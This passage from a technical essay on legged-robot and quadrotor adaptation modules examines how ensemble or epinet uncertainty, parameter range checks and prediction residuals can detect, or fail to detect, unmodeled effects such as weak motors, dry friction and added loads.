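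The epinet is the sum of a part with fixed random weights and a part with trainable weights. Suppose that, for a familiar history, the fixed part outputs +0.3 for one random list and −0.2 for another. Both estimates should equal the same correct vector, so training makes the trainable part output −0.3 and +0.2, and the disagreement disappears. For an unfamiliar history, the fixed part might output +0.5 and −0.4 while the trainable part outputs only −0.1 and +0.2, which leaves a gap of 0.6. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses an epinet to estimate future rewards, also relies on the fixed part for variation where data is sparse. But a gap is not guaranteed, because the trainable part may generalize well enough to cancel the fixed part on an unfamiliar history too.

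The spread also omits one kind of uncertainty. GRAM trains every estimate with squared error, and for a given history the expected error splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2 = \operatorname{Var}(z\mid h) + \lVert \mathbb{E}[z\mid h]-\bar z\rVert^2 + s^2$$

Training can bring the mean estimate $\bar z$ closer to $\mathbb{E}[z\mid h]$ and shrink the spread $s^2$ towards zero, but it can't reduce $\operatorname{Var}(z\mid h)$, the uncertainty about $z$ that remains given the history $h$. If a Go2 stands still, its history fits many values of friction, yet all eight estimates can agree on the average of those values. A small spread therefore suggests that training contained similar histories, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

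### How the spread changes the gait

GRAM doesn't raise an alarm. It uses the spread to move the policy's input from the mean estimate towards a fixed vector $z_{\text{rob}}$, which consists of eight zeros:

$$\hat z = \alpha\,\bar z + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{rob}}, \qquad \alpha = \exp\!\big(-\beta\,\max(0,\, s^2-\delta)\big)$$

This $\alpha$ is a blending weight, not a false-alarm rate. At 1 the policy adapts fully, and near 0 it ignores the estimate.

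The policy responds to the zeros because of how Queeney and colleagues trained it. In some simulated environments it received the true latent vector, as in RMA. In others it received the zeros while an adversary, a second policy rewarded for making the first one fail, shoved the robot 5% of the time. By the end of training, a shove could change the robot's speed by 1 m/s. The environments switched roles between updates, so a single walk could include both kinds of training. The policy therefore learned a precise gait for good estimates and a sturdier one for the zeros.

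The module's training data also includes walks with the zeros as input. Without these walks, the sturdier gait would itself produce unfamiliar histories, and the spread might stay high after its original cause had gone. However, partial blends occur only during deployment, so the policy has to handle inputs between the two settings that it was not trained on.

Both constants come from a validation set of spreads, recorded in familiar simulated conditions at the end of training. The threshold $\delta$ is the 90% quantile $q_{90}$, and $\beta$ makes $\alpha$ equal 0.01 at the 99% quantile $q_{99}$:

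$$\beta = \frac{\ln 100}{q_{99}-q_{90}} \approx \frac{4.6}{q_{99}-q_{90}}$$

If the quantiles are 0.20 and 0.30, then $\beta$ is about 46. The estimate keeps its full weight when the spread is 0.20 or less, half its weight at 0.215, and a tenth at 0.25.

The threshold $\delta$ is set so that about 10% of normal validation steps exceed it. At 50 steps a second, an alarm at $\delta$ would flag about 300 normal steps a minute, and one at $\alpha$ = 0.01 would still flag about 30. A stop signal triggered this often would halt the robot repeatedly. With a gradual blend, these false alarms do little harm because the robot only walks a little more cautiously for a moment. If the spread's upper tail is exponential, $\alpha$ still averages 0.93 in normal operation and falls below one half on about 7% of steps.

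A usable alarm would need a stricter rule, such as counting how often $\alpha$ falls below 0.01 in ten seconds. Successive histories share 15 of their 16 steps, so ten seconds contain only about 31 non-overlapping histories. If these are independent and the alarm requires four low values among them, normal walking would trigger it less than once in an eight-hour shift. A change that pushed 20% of histories below 0.01, an assumed figure, would trigger it in 89% of ten-second windows. Queeney and colleagues report returns and $\alpha$ values, but no detection or false-alarm rates.

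### What the simulations show

As before, the training range was up to 3 kg of added mass and flat, solid ground. Queeney and colleagues tested the policies under four "near" changes: a 6 kg load, a 5° incline, ground with 5 cm of roughness, and a frozen back hip. The four "far" changes were a 9 kg load, a 10° incline, 10 cm of roughness, and a randomly chosen frozen joint. The table gives average returns, scaled from 0 to 1, for following a commanded speed.

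| Policy | Familiar | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Robust, trained against an adversary | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive, with an ordinary adaptation module | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Plain domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GRAM without the uncertainty module | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GRAM with separate normal and adversarial runs | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
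| Two policies with an uncertainty switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

GRAM nearly matches the adaptive policy in familiar conditions and the robust policy in far ones, but most of this benefit comes from joint training rather than the uncertainty signal. In far conditions, joint training without the uncertainty module raised the return from the adaptive policy's 0.42 to 0.55, and the module added another 0.03. In near conditions, the return was 0.01 lower with the module.

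Mixing normal and adversarial training within the same walk mattered more. When Queeney and colleagues used separate walks for the two, the far return fell from 0.58 to 0.46, plausibly because the adaptive gait in mixed walks also has to recover from the awkward positions that shoves put the robot in.

The last row of the table is the closest to an alarm. This version switched between separately trained adaptive and robust policies when the uncertainty crossed a threshold. In far conditions it scored 0.41, while the robust policy alone scored 0.59. A reliable switch should have closed much of that gap. The threshold may have been too high, the switch may have come too late, or the robust policy may have performed poorly when it took over mid-stumble. The returns can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that an uncertainty threshold can fail to help even when a better policy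 is available.

The $\alpha$ values are better evidence that the spread responds to unfamiliar dynamics. Under the near and far changes, the average of the lowest quarter of $\alpha$ values became low while the overall average stayed moderate, so the spread was high at some steps and normal at many others. An alarm that counts low $\alpha$ values would keep the part of this signal that is lost by averaging $\alpha$ over a whole run.

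The earlier comparison of 3 kg and 9 kg training limits also tests whether $\alpha$ reflects unfamiliar loads or only how hard the robot is working. With the 3 kg limit, $\alpha$ fell under heavy loads, including 9 kg. With the 9 kg limit, it stayed high across the wider range, including at 9 kg. If $\alpha$ measured only effort, it should have fallen at 9 kg in both cases. However, the policy also changed, and a robot that has practised with 9 kg walks differently under that load, so the experiment doesn't isolate the estimator.

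### What the hardware trials add

On the real Go2, GRAM completed all 15 trials with the payload, the whiteboard and the foam, while the robust policy completed 12 and the adaptive policy 2. GRAM was also the fastest on the easier courses, averaging 8.2 seconds, compared with 8.7 for the robust policy and 9.4 for the adaptive one.

The advantage over the adaptive policy is far too large to be chance. The advantage over the robust policy is less certain, because the robust policy failed only three times. If three failures were distributed at random among the two policies' 30 runs, all three would be the robust policy's about 11% of the time. Queeney and colleagues tested the versions without the uncertainty module only in simulation, so the hardware trials don't show how much the module contributed. Joint training alone might have produced most of the 15 successes.

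The trials also don't test whether the thresholds would work for an alarm. Like residual limits calibrated in simulation, they may be too low for a healthy real robot, whose spread could exceed $\delta$ on far more than 10% of steps. The robot might still walk well, because the sturdier gait also works on flat ground, but an alarm would sound too often.

### Ensembles of adaptation modules

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Phys2Real*, trained ten adaptation modules for a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block across a table. Each module reads the last ten steps and estimates where the block's centre of mass lies along its stem. This is an explicit estimate, in centimetres. Each module $i$ outputs a mean $\theta_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the ensemble's total uncertainty is

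$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{10}\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{10}\sum_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The aleatoric part captures uncertainty that GRAM's spread misses. Before the arm touches the block, the history contains almost no information about the block's balance, so well-trained modules can all predict a large variance while agreeing on the mean. In one plotted run, the uncertainty was high at first, fell as the arm pushed the block, and rose again when contact ended at about 55 seconds.

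An alarm should keep aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate, because an alarm on the total would sound whenever the arm let go of an ordinary block. High aleatoric uncertainty with low epistemic uncertainty indicates that the robot needs more informative motion, while high epistemic uncertainty suggests that the history is unlike the training data. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) makes the same split in an ensemble that predicts ground traction from terrain features and the robot's velocity. Unfamiliar ground could raise that ensemble's epistemic uncertainty directly because terrain features are an input, but a heavy payload would probably affect it much less.

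Wang and colleagues used the modules' uncertainty to decide how far to trust them. GPT-5 estimated the centre of mass from photographs, and the system averaged this estimate with the modules' estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. In the plotted run, GPT-5 estimated 4.0 cm with an uncertainty of 1.4 cm, and the true value was about 6 cm. If the modules estimate 2 cm with an uncertainty of 3 cm before contact, the combined estimate is 3.6 cm. If they estimate 6.2 cm with an uncertainty of 0.5 cm after some pushing, the combined estimate is about 6.0 cm.

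With a weight near the top of the block, the combined system succeeded in 12 of 21 trials, compared with 3 for the modules alone, 1 for the photographs alone, and 19 when the system received the true value. This suggests that the uncertainty is useful for weighting estimates, although the main comparison doesn't include a fixed-weight average, which might also have helped. The results provide little evidence about alarms, because the true centre of mass was within the range of −3.5 to 7.5 cm that the randomized policy trained on.

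An earlier system, described in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022), used an ensemble's disagreement to set how cautious a policy should be. Several networks estimated physical parameters, and the policy received the mean and standard deviation of their estimates and guarded against the worst cases within the interval these defined. In one task, an arm had to choose a box for a peg of unknown size. A few movements reveal how strongly the arm responds to commands, but the peg's size stays unknown until the arm tries to insert it. The networks were trained with plain squared error and did not predict a variance, so with enough data they could all agree on the average peg size. The interval would then be too narrow to make the policy cautious when it chooses a box.

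### Disagreement about predictions and rewards

Recent systems also measure disagreement in quantities other than the parameter estimate. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) takes an estimate of a legged robot's dynamics as input and predicts the next state with several output networks. It uses the variance of their predictions to keep the policy from exploiting situations that the model predicts badly. This variance is available before the next state occurs, whereas a prediction residual can be computed only after that state is measured. But the variance can't replace the residual, because the networks may agree on a wrong prediction. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, accordingly treats ensemble disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and not as a complete anomaly score.

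*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses disagreement among *critics*, networks that estimate how much reward the robot can still expect. It claims that any change in dynamics changes the correct reward estimates by at least a proportional amount, so the variance among the critics' estimates is guaranteed to reveal the change. This claim is too strong. If a robot's feet never slide, slightly more friction changes neither its motion nor its rewards. The proof also uses an upper bound on the effect of a change as if it were a lower bound. Even when the correct estimates do change, the critics still output the estimates they learned under the old dynamics, and these need not disagree.

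### When all the estimates agree and are wrong

The epinet and the ensembles of modules can detect a change only through the history it produces. Xie and colleagues call a parameter value non-identifiable if another value gives histories with the same probability distribution. The same reasoning applies to an unmodeled effect. If a robot on foam produces the same distribution of histories as a robot on solid ground with 2 kg of added mass, the distribution of the spread is also the same. An alarm that sounds on 1% of the familiar histories with added mass then sounds on 1% of the histories from foam.

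Disagreement between modules can stay small even when readings from a load outside the training range only partly resemble the training data. In the earlier example with one noisy mass measurement, the training masses went up to 3 kg and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 kg. A 5 kg load gives a typical reading of 5 kg, but so does a 3 kg load when the noise is 2 kg. Among 80 million training readings, about 170,000 would be above 5 kg. Ten well-trained modules would therefore all have learned the best estimate for a 5 kg reading, which is 2.63 kg. They would disagree little, even though this estimate is 2.4 kg too low for the 5 kg load.

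Disagreement can also miss errors that all the networks share for other reasons. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on an artificial curve that was hard to fit in one region and had almost no noise there. The networks made a systematic error in that region, but their disagreement stayed low. Their predicted noise rose instead, so the error was wrongly counted as aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. Adaptation modules trained in the same simulator also all lack whatever it leaves out, even if they start from different random weights.

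In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the epinet directly on unfamiliar inputs by showing image classifiers pictures of objects from outside their training classes. The classifier with an epinet separated these from familiar pictures better than ensembles of up to 30 networks did, but not much better than random guessing. The ensembles were, on average, more confident about the unfamiliar pictures than about the familiar ones. The test used the probability of the most likely class as its score, not the spread that GRAM uses, and a motion history differs greatly from a photograph. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an epinet's estimates will disagree on a history whenever a person would call the situation new.

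Lu and colleagues suggest preparing the network better for unfamiliar inputs, for instance by adding altered examples to the training data. For a walking robot, an engineer could simulate soft ground, slack gears and locked joints, and train the epinet so that its estimates differ from one another on those histories. The spread would then probably increase when the robot met similar effects, but the engineer would have to think of those effects in advance.

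## Why do some unmodeled effects leave no trace in either signal?

An unmodeled effect goes unnoticed when some robot inside the training range would have moved in the same way under the same commands. If the dynamics model is linear in its parameters, an engineer can calculate exactly how closely such a robot could match the observed motion. The rigid-body equation behind the earlier least-squares fit is linear in this way, and *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) attributes the wide use of such fits to this linearity.

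### Splitting an effect into a shift and a remainder

Let $F$ list the forces at all time steps of a recorded motion, and let $\theta$ hold the true parameters. Each column of the matrix $Y$ contains the forces that one unit of one parameter would contribute. An unmodeled effect adds another list of forces, $d$, so without noise $F = Y\theta + d$. The least-squares formula then gives

$$\hat\theta = \theta + (Y^TY)^{-1}Y^Td, \qquad r = F - Y\hat\theta = d - Pd, \qquad P = Y(Y^TY)^{-1}Y^T$$

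The matrix $P$ picks out the part of $d$ that a change in the parameters can imitate. This part, $Pd$, shifts the estimate and disappears from the residual. The remainder, $d - Pd$, has no effect on the estimate and becomes the residual of any adaptive predictor that uses $\hat\theta$. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up to that of the whole effect:

$$\lVert d\rVert^2 = \lVert Pd\rVert^2 + \lVert d-Pd\rVert^2$$

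The range check raises an alarm if the shift pushes an estimate past its training limit, and the residual alarm sounds if the remainder stands out from the noise. Both can happen at once. Neither happens when every estimate stays within its training range and the remainder is zero or too small to distinguish from the noise.

How much of an effect the fit absorbs depends mostly on how closely the effect resembles something the parameters describe. If 26 parameters are fitted to 192 numbers (16 time steps of twelve joints), they absorb on average only 26/192, or about 14%, of the squared size of a force pattern unrelated to the motion. But real effects are usually related to the motion. Friction opposes it, much as damping does, and a weak motor scales it down, much as extra mass does.

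### A cart with a weak motor or a sticky bearing

Take a cart on a straight track. Its simulator computes the force needed for a motion as

$$F = m\,a + b\,v$$

where $a$ is acceleration, $v$ is speed, $m$ is mass and $b$ is the damping coefficient, which describes a drag that grows with speed. The real cart has $m$ = 10 kg and $b$ = 2 N per m/s. Training covered masses from 8 to 12 kg and damping from 0 to 4. Unlike the Go2's simulator, this one has no parameter for motor strength, so a weak motor is an unmodeled effect.

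A motor at 85% strength delivers 0.85$F$ when the command is $F$. The real cart therefore obeys $0.85F = 10a + 2v$, and dividing by 0.85 gives

$$F = 11.76\,a + 2.35\,v$$

This equation has exactly the same form as the model, so a mass of 11.76 kg and a damping of 2.35 fit every possible motion without error. Both values also lie within the training range. Neither alarm therefore goes off, no matter how long the cart drives or how precise its sensors are.

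At 80% strength, the fit gives a mass of 12.5 kg and a damping of 2.5. The residual is still zero, but the mass is now over its limit, so the range check raises an alarm. This happens only if the cart accelerates. At constant speed, $a$ is zero and the mass drops out of the equation, so the data determine only the damping, which is well within its range.

Now suppose the motor is healthy but a damaged bearing adds 3 N of dry friction, a drag that is the same at every speed. At a steady 2 m/s the cart needs 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 N. In the model, all of this force is damping, so the estimate is $b$ = 7/2 = 3.5 and there is no alarm. At a steady 1 m/s the cart needs 5 N, so the estimate is $b$ = 5, which triggers the range check.

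If the engineer fits equal numbers of samples from both speeds together, least squares gives

$$b = \frac{1\cdot 5 + 2\cdot 7}{1^2+2^2} = 3.8$$

The estimate is back inside the range, but it no longer fits either speed. It predicts 3.8 N at 1 m/s, where the cart needs 5 N, and 7.6 N at 2 m/s, where the cart needs 7 N, so the errors are +1.2 and −0.6 N. Measured by squared force, the single parameter accounts for 90% of the friction, and the remaining 10% is in the residual.

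Whether this error is large enough to raise an alarm depends on how the monitor averages the readings. If the noise in each force reading has a standard deviation of 2 N, a single error of 1.2 N is unremarkable. Averaging 100 independent readings at 1 m/s reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 N, so a mean error of 1.2 N is six standard deviations from zero. The monitor should average the errors at each speed separately, because the mean error over all samples is only 0.3 N.

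| Hidden change | Motion | Fitted mass (kg) | Fitted damping | Error left over | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor at 85% | varied | 11.76 | 2.35 | none | none |
| Motor at 80% | varied | 12.5 | 2.5 | none | range |
| Motor at 80% | constant speed | undetermined | 2.5 | none | none |
| 3 N dry friction | steady 2 m/s | undetermined | 3.5 | none | none |
| 3 N dry friction | steady 1 m/s | undetermined | 5 | none | range |
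| 3 N dry friction | both speeds pooled | undetermined | 3.8 | +1.2 and −0.6 N | residual, after averaging |

A fixed predictor would detect the 85% motor if an engineer had fitted it to this cart while the cart was healthy. At a steady 2 m/s, it would predict a command of 4 N, but the actual command would be 4.7 N, and the difference would persist. But a fixed predictor meant for every cart in the training range needs a much wider threshold. A healthy cart with a damping of 4 needs 8 N at that speed, so a threshold wide enough to avoid flagging that cart is too wide to detect the weak motor.

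### What more varied motion can reveal

Driving at a second speed exposed the dry friction because damping grows with speed while dry friction stays constant. An engineer who suspected friction could add it to the model as a constant force $c$ alongside the damping coefficient $b$. With data from 2 m/s alone, every pair with $2b + c = 7$ fits equally well. With data from 1 m/s as well, only the correct pair fits, $b = 2$ and $c = 3$.

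Driving the cart cannot reveal the 85% motor, even with motor strength $s$ added as a parameter, because the cart's motion depends only on the ratios $m/s$ and $b/s$. A 10 kg cart with the 85% motor and an 11.76 kg cart with a full-strength one respond identically to every command, provided their damping differs in the same proportion. Mass, damping and motor strength are therefore non-identifiable from motion alone, and the engineer needs an independently known quantity to separate them. For example, adding a 1 kg weight to the cart raises the estimated mass by 1 kg with a full-strength motor but by 1.18 kg with the 85% motor.

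Engineers plan robot calibration motions with this in mind. *Probabilistic Latent Variable Modeling for Dynamic Friction Identification and Estimation* (2024) describes repeated test motions that excite a robot's *base parameters*, the smallest set of parameter combinations that its motion can determine. During normal work, the task dictates the motion, and an adaptation module may receive only half a second of data. In that time, the cart with the damaged bearing may roll at just one speed $v$. The damping estimate is then $2 + 3/v$ with no residual, which gives 3.5 at 2 m/s and 5 at 1 m/s. This change with speed is evidence of a missing effect, but a check on limits responds only below 1.5 m/s, where the estimate exceeds 4.

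Poor excitation also causes false alarms. Oaki, Yamane and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm*, fitted 39 parameters to a seven-joint arm and repeated the fit with the same motion 26 days later. The median parameter changed by 4.1%, but a tenth of the values changed by more than about 73%, and the worst by 689%. Yet when a model fitted to one run predicted the torques of the other, its error was less than 0.8% larger than that of the other run's own model. The unstable parameters were those that the motion hardly excited. An estimate 98 times its standard error changed by less than 1%, while the one that changed most was only 1.7 times its standard error.

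On the same arm, changes in the fitted parameters can closely match the effect of a motor fault. Oaki's team had no torque sensor, so they calculated torque from the commanded motor current. They point out that a uniform error in this conversion would scale all fitted parameters by the same factor and change nothing else, just as the weak motor does on the cart. When they repeated the fit 200 times with a separate error of ±10% for each joint, the median parameter changed by 6%, but the prediction error on other test motions changed by at most 1.26%.

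Leaving dry friction out of the arm's model raised the prediction error on test motions by no more than 0.9%. Either the arm has little dry friction or the model's damping coefficients absorb most of it. Other errors, probably in large part from the coarse angle sensors, amounted to about 27% of the typical torque and could hide any friction the coefficients don't absorb.

### Confidence in the wrong value

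Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct an absorbed effect. With 2 N of noise and 10,000 readings at 2 m/s, the cart's estimated damping is 3.50 with a standard error of 0.01, although the true value is 2. Statisticians call 3.5 the *pseudo-true* value, the value the estimate settles on when the model is wrong. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020), a paper on models of electrical activity in cells, warns that the usual error bars describe confidence in the pseudo-true value and give no information about the true one.

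Adding a flexible error term to the model, so that the parameters don't have to account for everything, isn't enough to separate unmodeled effects from wrong parameter values. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) shows that if the error term can take any smooth form, every choice of parameters can fit the data with a suitable error term. A damping of 3.5 with no error and a damping of 2 with an error of 3 N explain the force at 2 m/s equally well. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes the same difficulty as an entanglement of errors from simplifications in the model with errors from wrong parameter values. To separate them, an engineer has to restrict the error term, for example by assuming that it doesn't depend on speed, and then needs data from different speeds.

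### From least squares to neural networks

No estimator can tell two robots apart if they produce the same histories, as in the earlier example of foam and added mass. This part of the argument holds even though adaptation modules don't solve a least-squares problem and walking robots aren't linear in friction or foot contact.

*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) reviews the closest statistical theory, which concerns methods that infer a simulator's parameters from data. These methods include neural networks trained on simulated examples, as adaptation modules are. They usually reduce the data to a few *summary statistics*, such as averages. A model is *compatible* in this theory if some parameter value reproduces the expected summaries, even if the model is wrong in other ways. For example, a cart with an 85% motor is compatible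 with its simulator. If the summaries are the average forces at each speed, a cart with dry friction is compatible at one speed but not at two.

Compressing data can hide the evidence that a model is wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a network estimated the centre of a cloud of 100 points in a plane. One version first compressed the cloud into two numbers, which are enough to locate the centre. Clouds with the wrong spread or with foreign points mixed in then produced summaries that looked normal. A version with four numbers detected both changes. RMA's latent estimate is a similar compression, so an unmodeled effect can change the robot's motion without noticeably changing the estimate, and then only the residual could reveal it.

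The least-squares split does not carry over to a trained network, which applies a fixed function learned from simulations instead of searching for the parameters that best fit the present data. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) draws this contrast between trained networks and *MCMC*, a slow sampling method that does a new calculation for every dataset. Once MCMC has converged, it gives the answer that the assumed model implies, even if the model is wrong. A network can give a different answer when real data differ from the simulations. Schmitt and colleagues observed this with a model of human reaction times, where the two methods agreed closely on clean data but disagreed considerably when unusual responses contaminated the data.

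*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and Warne, 2026) attributes such errors to extrapolation, which happens when no parameter value reproduces the observed summaries. According to *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), earlier studies found that even a moderate mismatch affects the accuracy of the estimates and of their stated uncertainty.

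A poor estimate can help a residual alarm by leaving a larger error. Least squares finds the parameters with the smallest total squared error on the recorded data, so a network's estimate can only match or exceed that error. The 2025 review considers it difficult to predict where a neural method's estimate will end up when the simulator is wrong. In its example, the simulator and the real process differ completely. One neural method settled near the parameter value that the reviewers considered sensible, while another's estimates clustered at the edge of the allowed range.

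A network trained on a limited range also tends to keep its estimates inside that range. For the cart with dry friction at 1 m/s, least squares gave a damping of 5 and no residual. An ideal network would output slightly less than 4, so the range check would not raise an alarm. But a force prediction based on this estimate would be below 4 N, while the cart needs 5 N, so the mismatch would still appear as a residual of at least 1 N.

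When the motion contains no information about a parameter, least squares has no unique solution, while a network outputs the training average. At constant speed, an ideal network would estimate the mass at about 10 kg whether the motor was at 100% or 80%.

Some recent methods try to learn the gap between simulator and reality. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) trains a network to estimate parameters together with an explicit error model, using several real observations with unknown true parameters. On test problems with deliberately wrong simulators, the method outperformed earlier ones on several measures. It should help with effects like dry friction at two speeds, where the simulator fails to reproduce the data. With the 85% motor there is no gap to learn, because the simulator reproduces every motion.

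### A heavy quadrotor and a weakly powered one

Quadrotors can show the same ambiguity as the weak motor and the heavy cart. *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (Zhang, Zhang and Mueller, 2026) argues that a heavy quadrotor can move exactly like a lighter one with weaker motors. The paper's test vehicle weighs 0.925 kg. If its propellers produced 10% less thrust, it would respond to commands like a 1.03 kg vehicle with full thrust, provided that the heavier vehicle's inertia and air drag were also 11% greater. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that a latent estimate corresponds to a whole class of vehicles that behave alike, rather than to one set of physical parameters.

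Their policy, like RMA's, relies on a latent estimate of eight numbers. To interpret these numbers, they recorded 20,000 pairs, each containing a simulated vehicle's 19 physical parameters and the resulting latent estimate. They then trained a decoder that generates many possible parameter sets for a single latent estimate.

The decoder uses *conditional flow matching*. It starts from a list of 19 random numbers, $\theta_0$, and moves it in small steps towards a plausible parameter set. In training, a true parameter set $\theta_1$ serves as the target, and the decoder sees points roughly on the straight line between the two. For each point it has to output the direction of travel:

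$$\text{loss} = \lVert v(\theta_\tau, \tau, \hat z) - (\theta_1-\theta_0)\rVert^2, \qquad \theta_\tau \approx (1-\tau)\theta_0 + \tau\theta_1$$

Here $\hat z$ is the latent estimate and $\tau$ runs from 0 at the random start to 1 at the target. After training, the decoder takes 50 steps, each in the direction it outputs. Different random starts lead to different vehicles that are all consistent with the same latent estimate.

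An ordinary network trained with squared error would output the average of these vehicles, which may not behave like any of them. Suppose the motion determines only the product of two parameters, such as the thrust coefficient and the motor's effectiveness, and this product is 1. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both fit the motion, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), does not, because its product is 1.56.

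Zhang and colleagues tested the decoder on recordings from real flights. They inserted the decoded parameters into a standard flight controller and compared its motor commands with the neural policy's. On the fastest figure-of-eight flight, the typical error was 0.032 of full motor speed for the decoder and 0.059 for an ordinary network that outputs one parameter set. The correlation with the policy's commands was 0.72 for the decoder and 0.08 for the ordinary network.

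In another flight, they attached a 100 g weight to the hovering vehicle, 10 cm from its centre. The latent estimate jumped at once, and the decoded commands stayed close to the policy's, with an error of 0.031 and a correlation of 0.81. The ordinary network did better here than in fast flight, with a correlation of 0.61, but its error was still twice that of the decoded commands.

They also tuned a higher-level controller during flight by simulating the decoded vehicles under various settings and choosing the best. Its position errors were 2.5, 3.8 and 12.9 cm at three speeds, compared with 4.6, 6.0 and 11.0 cm for a controller tuned by hand. Each controller made only one three-lap flight at each speed, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

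The result was more useful in a simulated test where the motors took roughly two to three times as long as usual to respond. Tuning with decoded vehicles reduced the typical heading error to 7.9°, from 14.3° with the hand-tuned controller. Tuning with small variations of the nominal vehicle reduced it only to 13.8°, which suggests that the latent estimate contained usable information about the slow motors. The position error also fell, from 0.71 to 0.55 m, but this improvement is less certain because the error varied a lot between runs.

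All of these tests judge a decoded vehicle by whether it leads to the right commands, even if its mass is wrong, and no flight compared a heavy vehicle with a weakly powered one. The results are therefore consistent with many vehicles sharing a latent estimate, but they don't prove it. In simulation, the decoder also predicted vertical motion less accurately than sideways motion, and mass and thrust matter most for vertical motion. Training also included a term that rewards latent vectors from which a network can reconstruct the physical parameters. RMA has no such term, so its latent estimates may be harder to decode.

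The decoder has a more basic limitation as an alarm because its training set contains only vehicles from the simulator. It can list the familiar causes that would explain a motion, but never an unmodeled one. It would represent a loose propeller as some combination of masses, inertias and motor strengths.

### Is absorption harmless?

There is a good argument for not raising an alarm over absorbed effects. A policy can produce the right motion without identifying why its robot moves sluggishly. The 10 kg cart with the weak motor needs the same commands as an 11.76 kg cart, and the policy was trained on such carts. An alarm would interrupt a robot that is working properly. Adaptation is meant to compensate for such effects, and this may be part of the reason the A1 could cross a foam mattress.

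The point-cloud experiment partly supports this view. The network with two summary numbers failed to detect the wrong spread and the foreign points, but its estimates of the centre stayed nearly as accurate. The network with four numbers detected both problems and made larger errors. However, Schmitt and colleagues measured only errors in the centre, which they had trained the network to estimate. If a later decision had depended on the spread, the two-number network would have given no warning that the spread was wrong.

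The equivalence may also hold only for the motions in the recorded history. If the cart has dry friction and all the data come from 2 m/s, the fitted damping is 3.5 and every prediction at that speed is exact. But when the cart approaches a loading dock at 0.5 m/s, the fitted model predicts that 1.75 N will maintain that speed, while the real cart needs 4 N. If the cart has stopped, 1.75 N won't move it.

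The weak motor's equivalence covers every motion only if the motor delivers 85% of every command, so it is less safe than it looks. Suppose a healthy motor can deliver up to 40 N. If the motor is weak because of a failing battery, its force may also stop increasing once the command reaches 30 N, which limits it to 25.5 N. In gentle driving, the cart is still indistinguishable from a healthy 11.76 kg cart. In an emergency stop from 3 m/s, the fitted model predicts a braking distance of 1.2 m, but the real cart needs 1.5 m. The residual alarm will probably sound during that stop, too late for the cart to start braking earlier.

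Oaki and colleagues found a similar weakness in models of their arm. They compared four models that were physically impossible in certain postures with one that had passed their checks. For random accelerations in the worst posture, the impossible models' predicted torques differed from the accepted model's by only 2.3% to 6.6%. For acceleration in one direction, they differed by 244% to 637% and had the wrong sign. The team calculated that a controller built on one of the impossible models would become unstable within milliseconds in those postures. The percentages are approximate because the accepted model was a substitute for the true arm, whose inertia nobody had measured, but a model can clearly predict most motions well and still be dangerous in a few.

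Absorption also uses up part of the training range. A healthy 10 kg cart can take on 2 kg before its estimated mass reaches the 12 kg limit, but with the 85% motor, 0.2 kg is enough to reach it. That alarm would be justified, because the cart now behaves like one outside the policy's training range, but an operator who unloaded it would be treating the wrong cause. Two effects can also offset each other. If the motor delivered 10% more than commanded, a 13 kg cart would appear to weigh 11.8 kg and raise no alarm.

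Maintenance is another reason to look for the true cause. *Physical AI* warns that retraining a robot after every deviation risks teaching it to compensate for wear, when a fault such as a loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration. The warning is about retraining, which takes hours or days, but an adaptation module compensates within a second and leaves no record unless someone stores its estimates.

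Experiments can therefore help show whether a particular absorbed effect is harmless. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* recommends validating a model with data far from those used to fit it and as close as possible to its intended use. For the cart, this would mean a crawl at 0.5 m/s and a full-power stop on an empty track. The crawl would expose the dry friction, and the stop would expose the motor's lower limit. Neither test would reveal that a motor delivers exactly 85% of every command, but the commands would still be right in that case.

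## Which physical effects does each signal expose?

A physical effect raises a fixed predictor's residual if it changes the state that follows from a given state and command. The size of the increase depends on the motion. A payload acts on the robot all the time, but a weak motor matters only while it is in use, and a delay matters only while the commands are changing. An adaptation module's parameter estimate shifts only if the change also resembles something the module learned to recognise in training.

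### Added load

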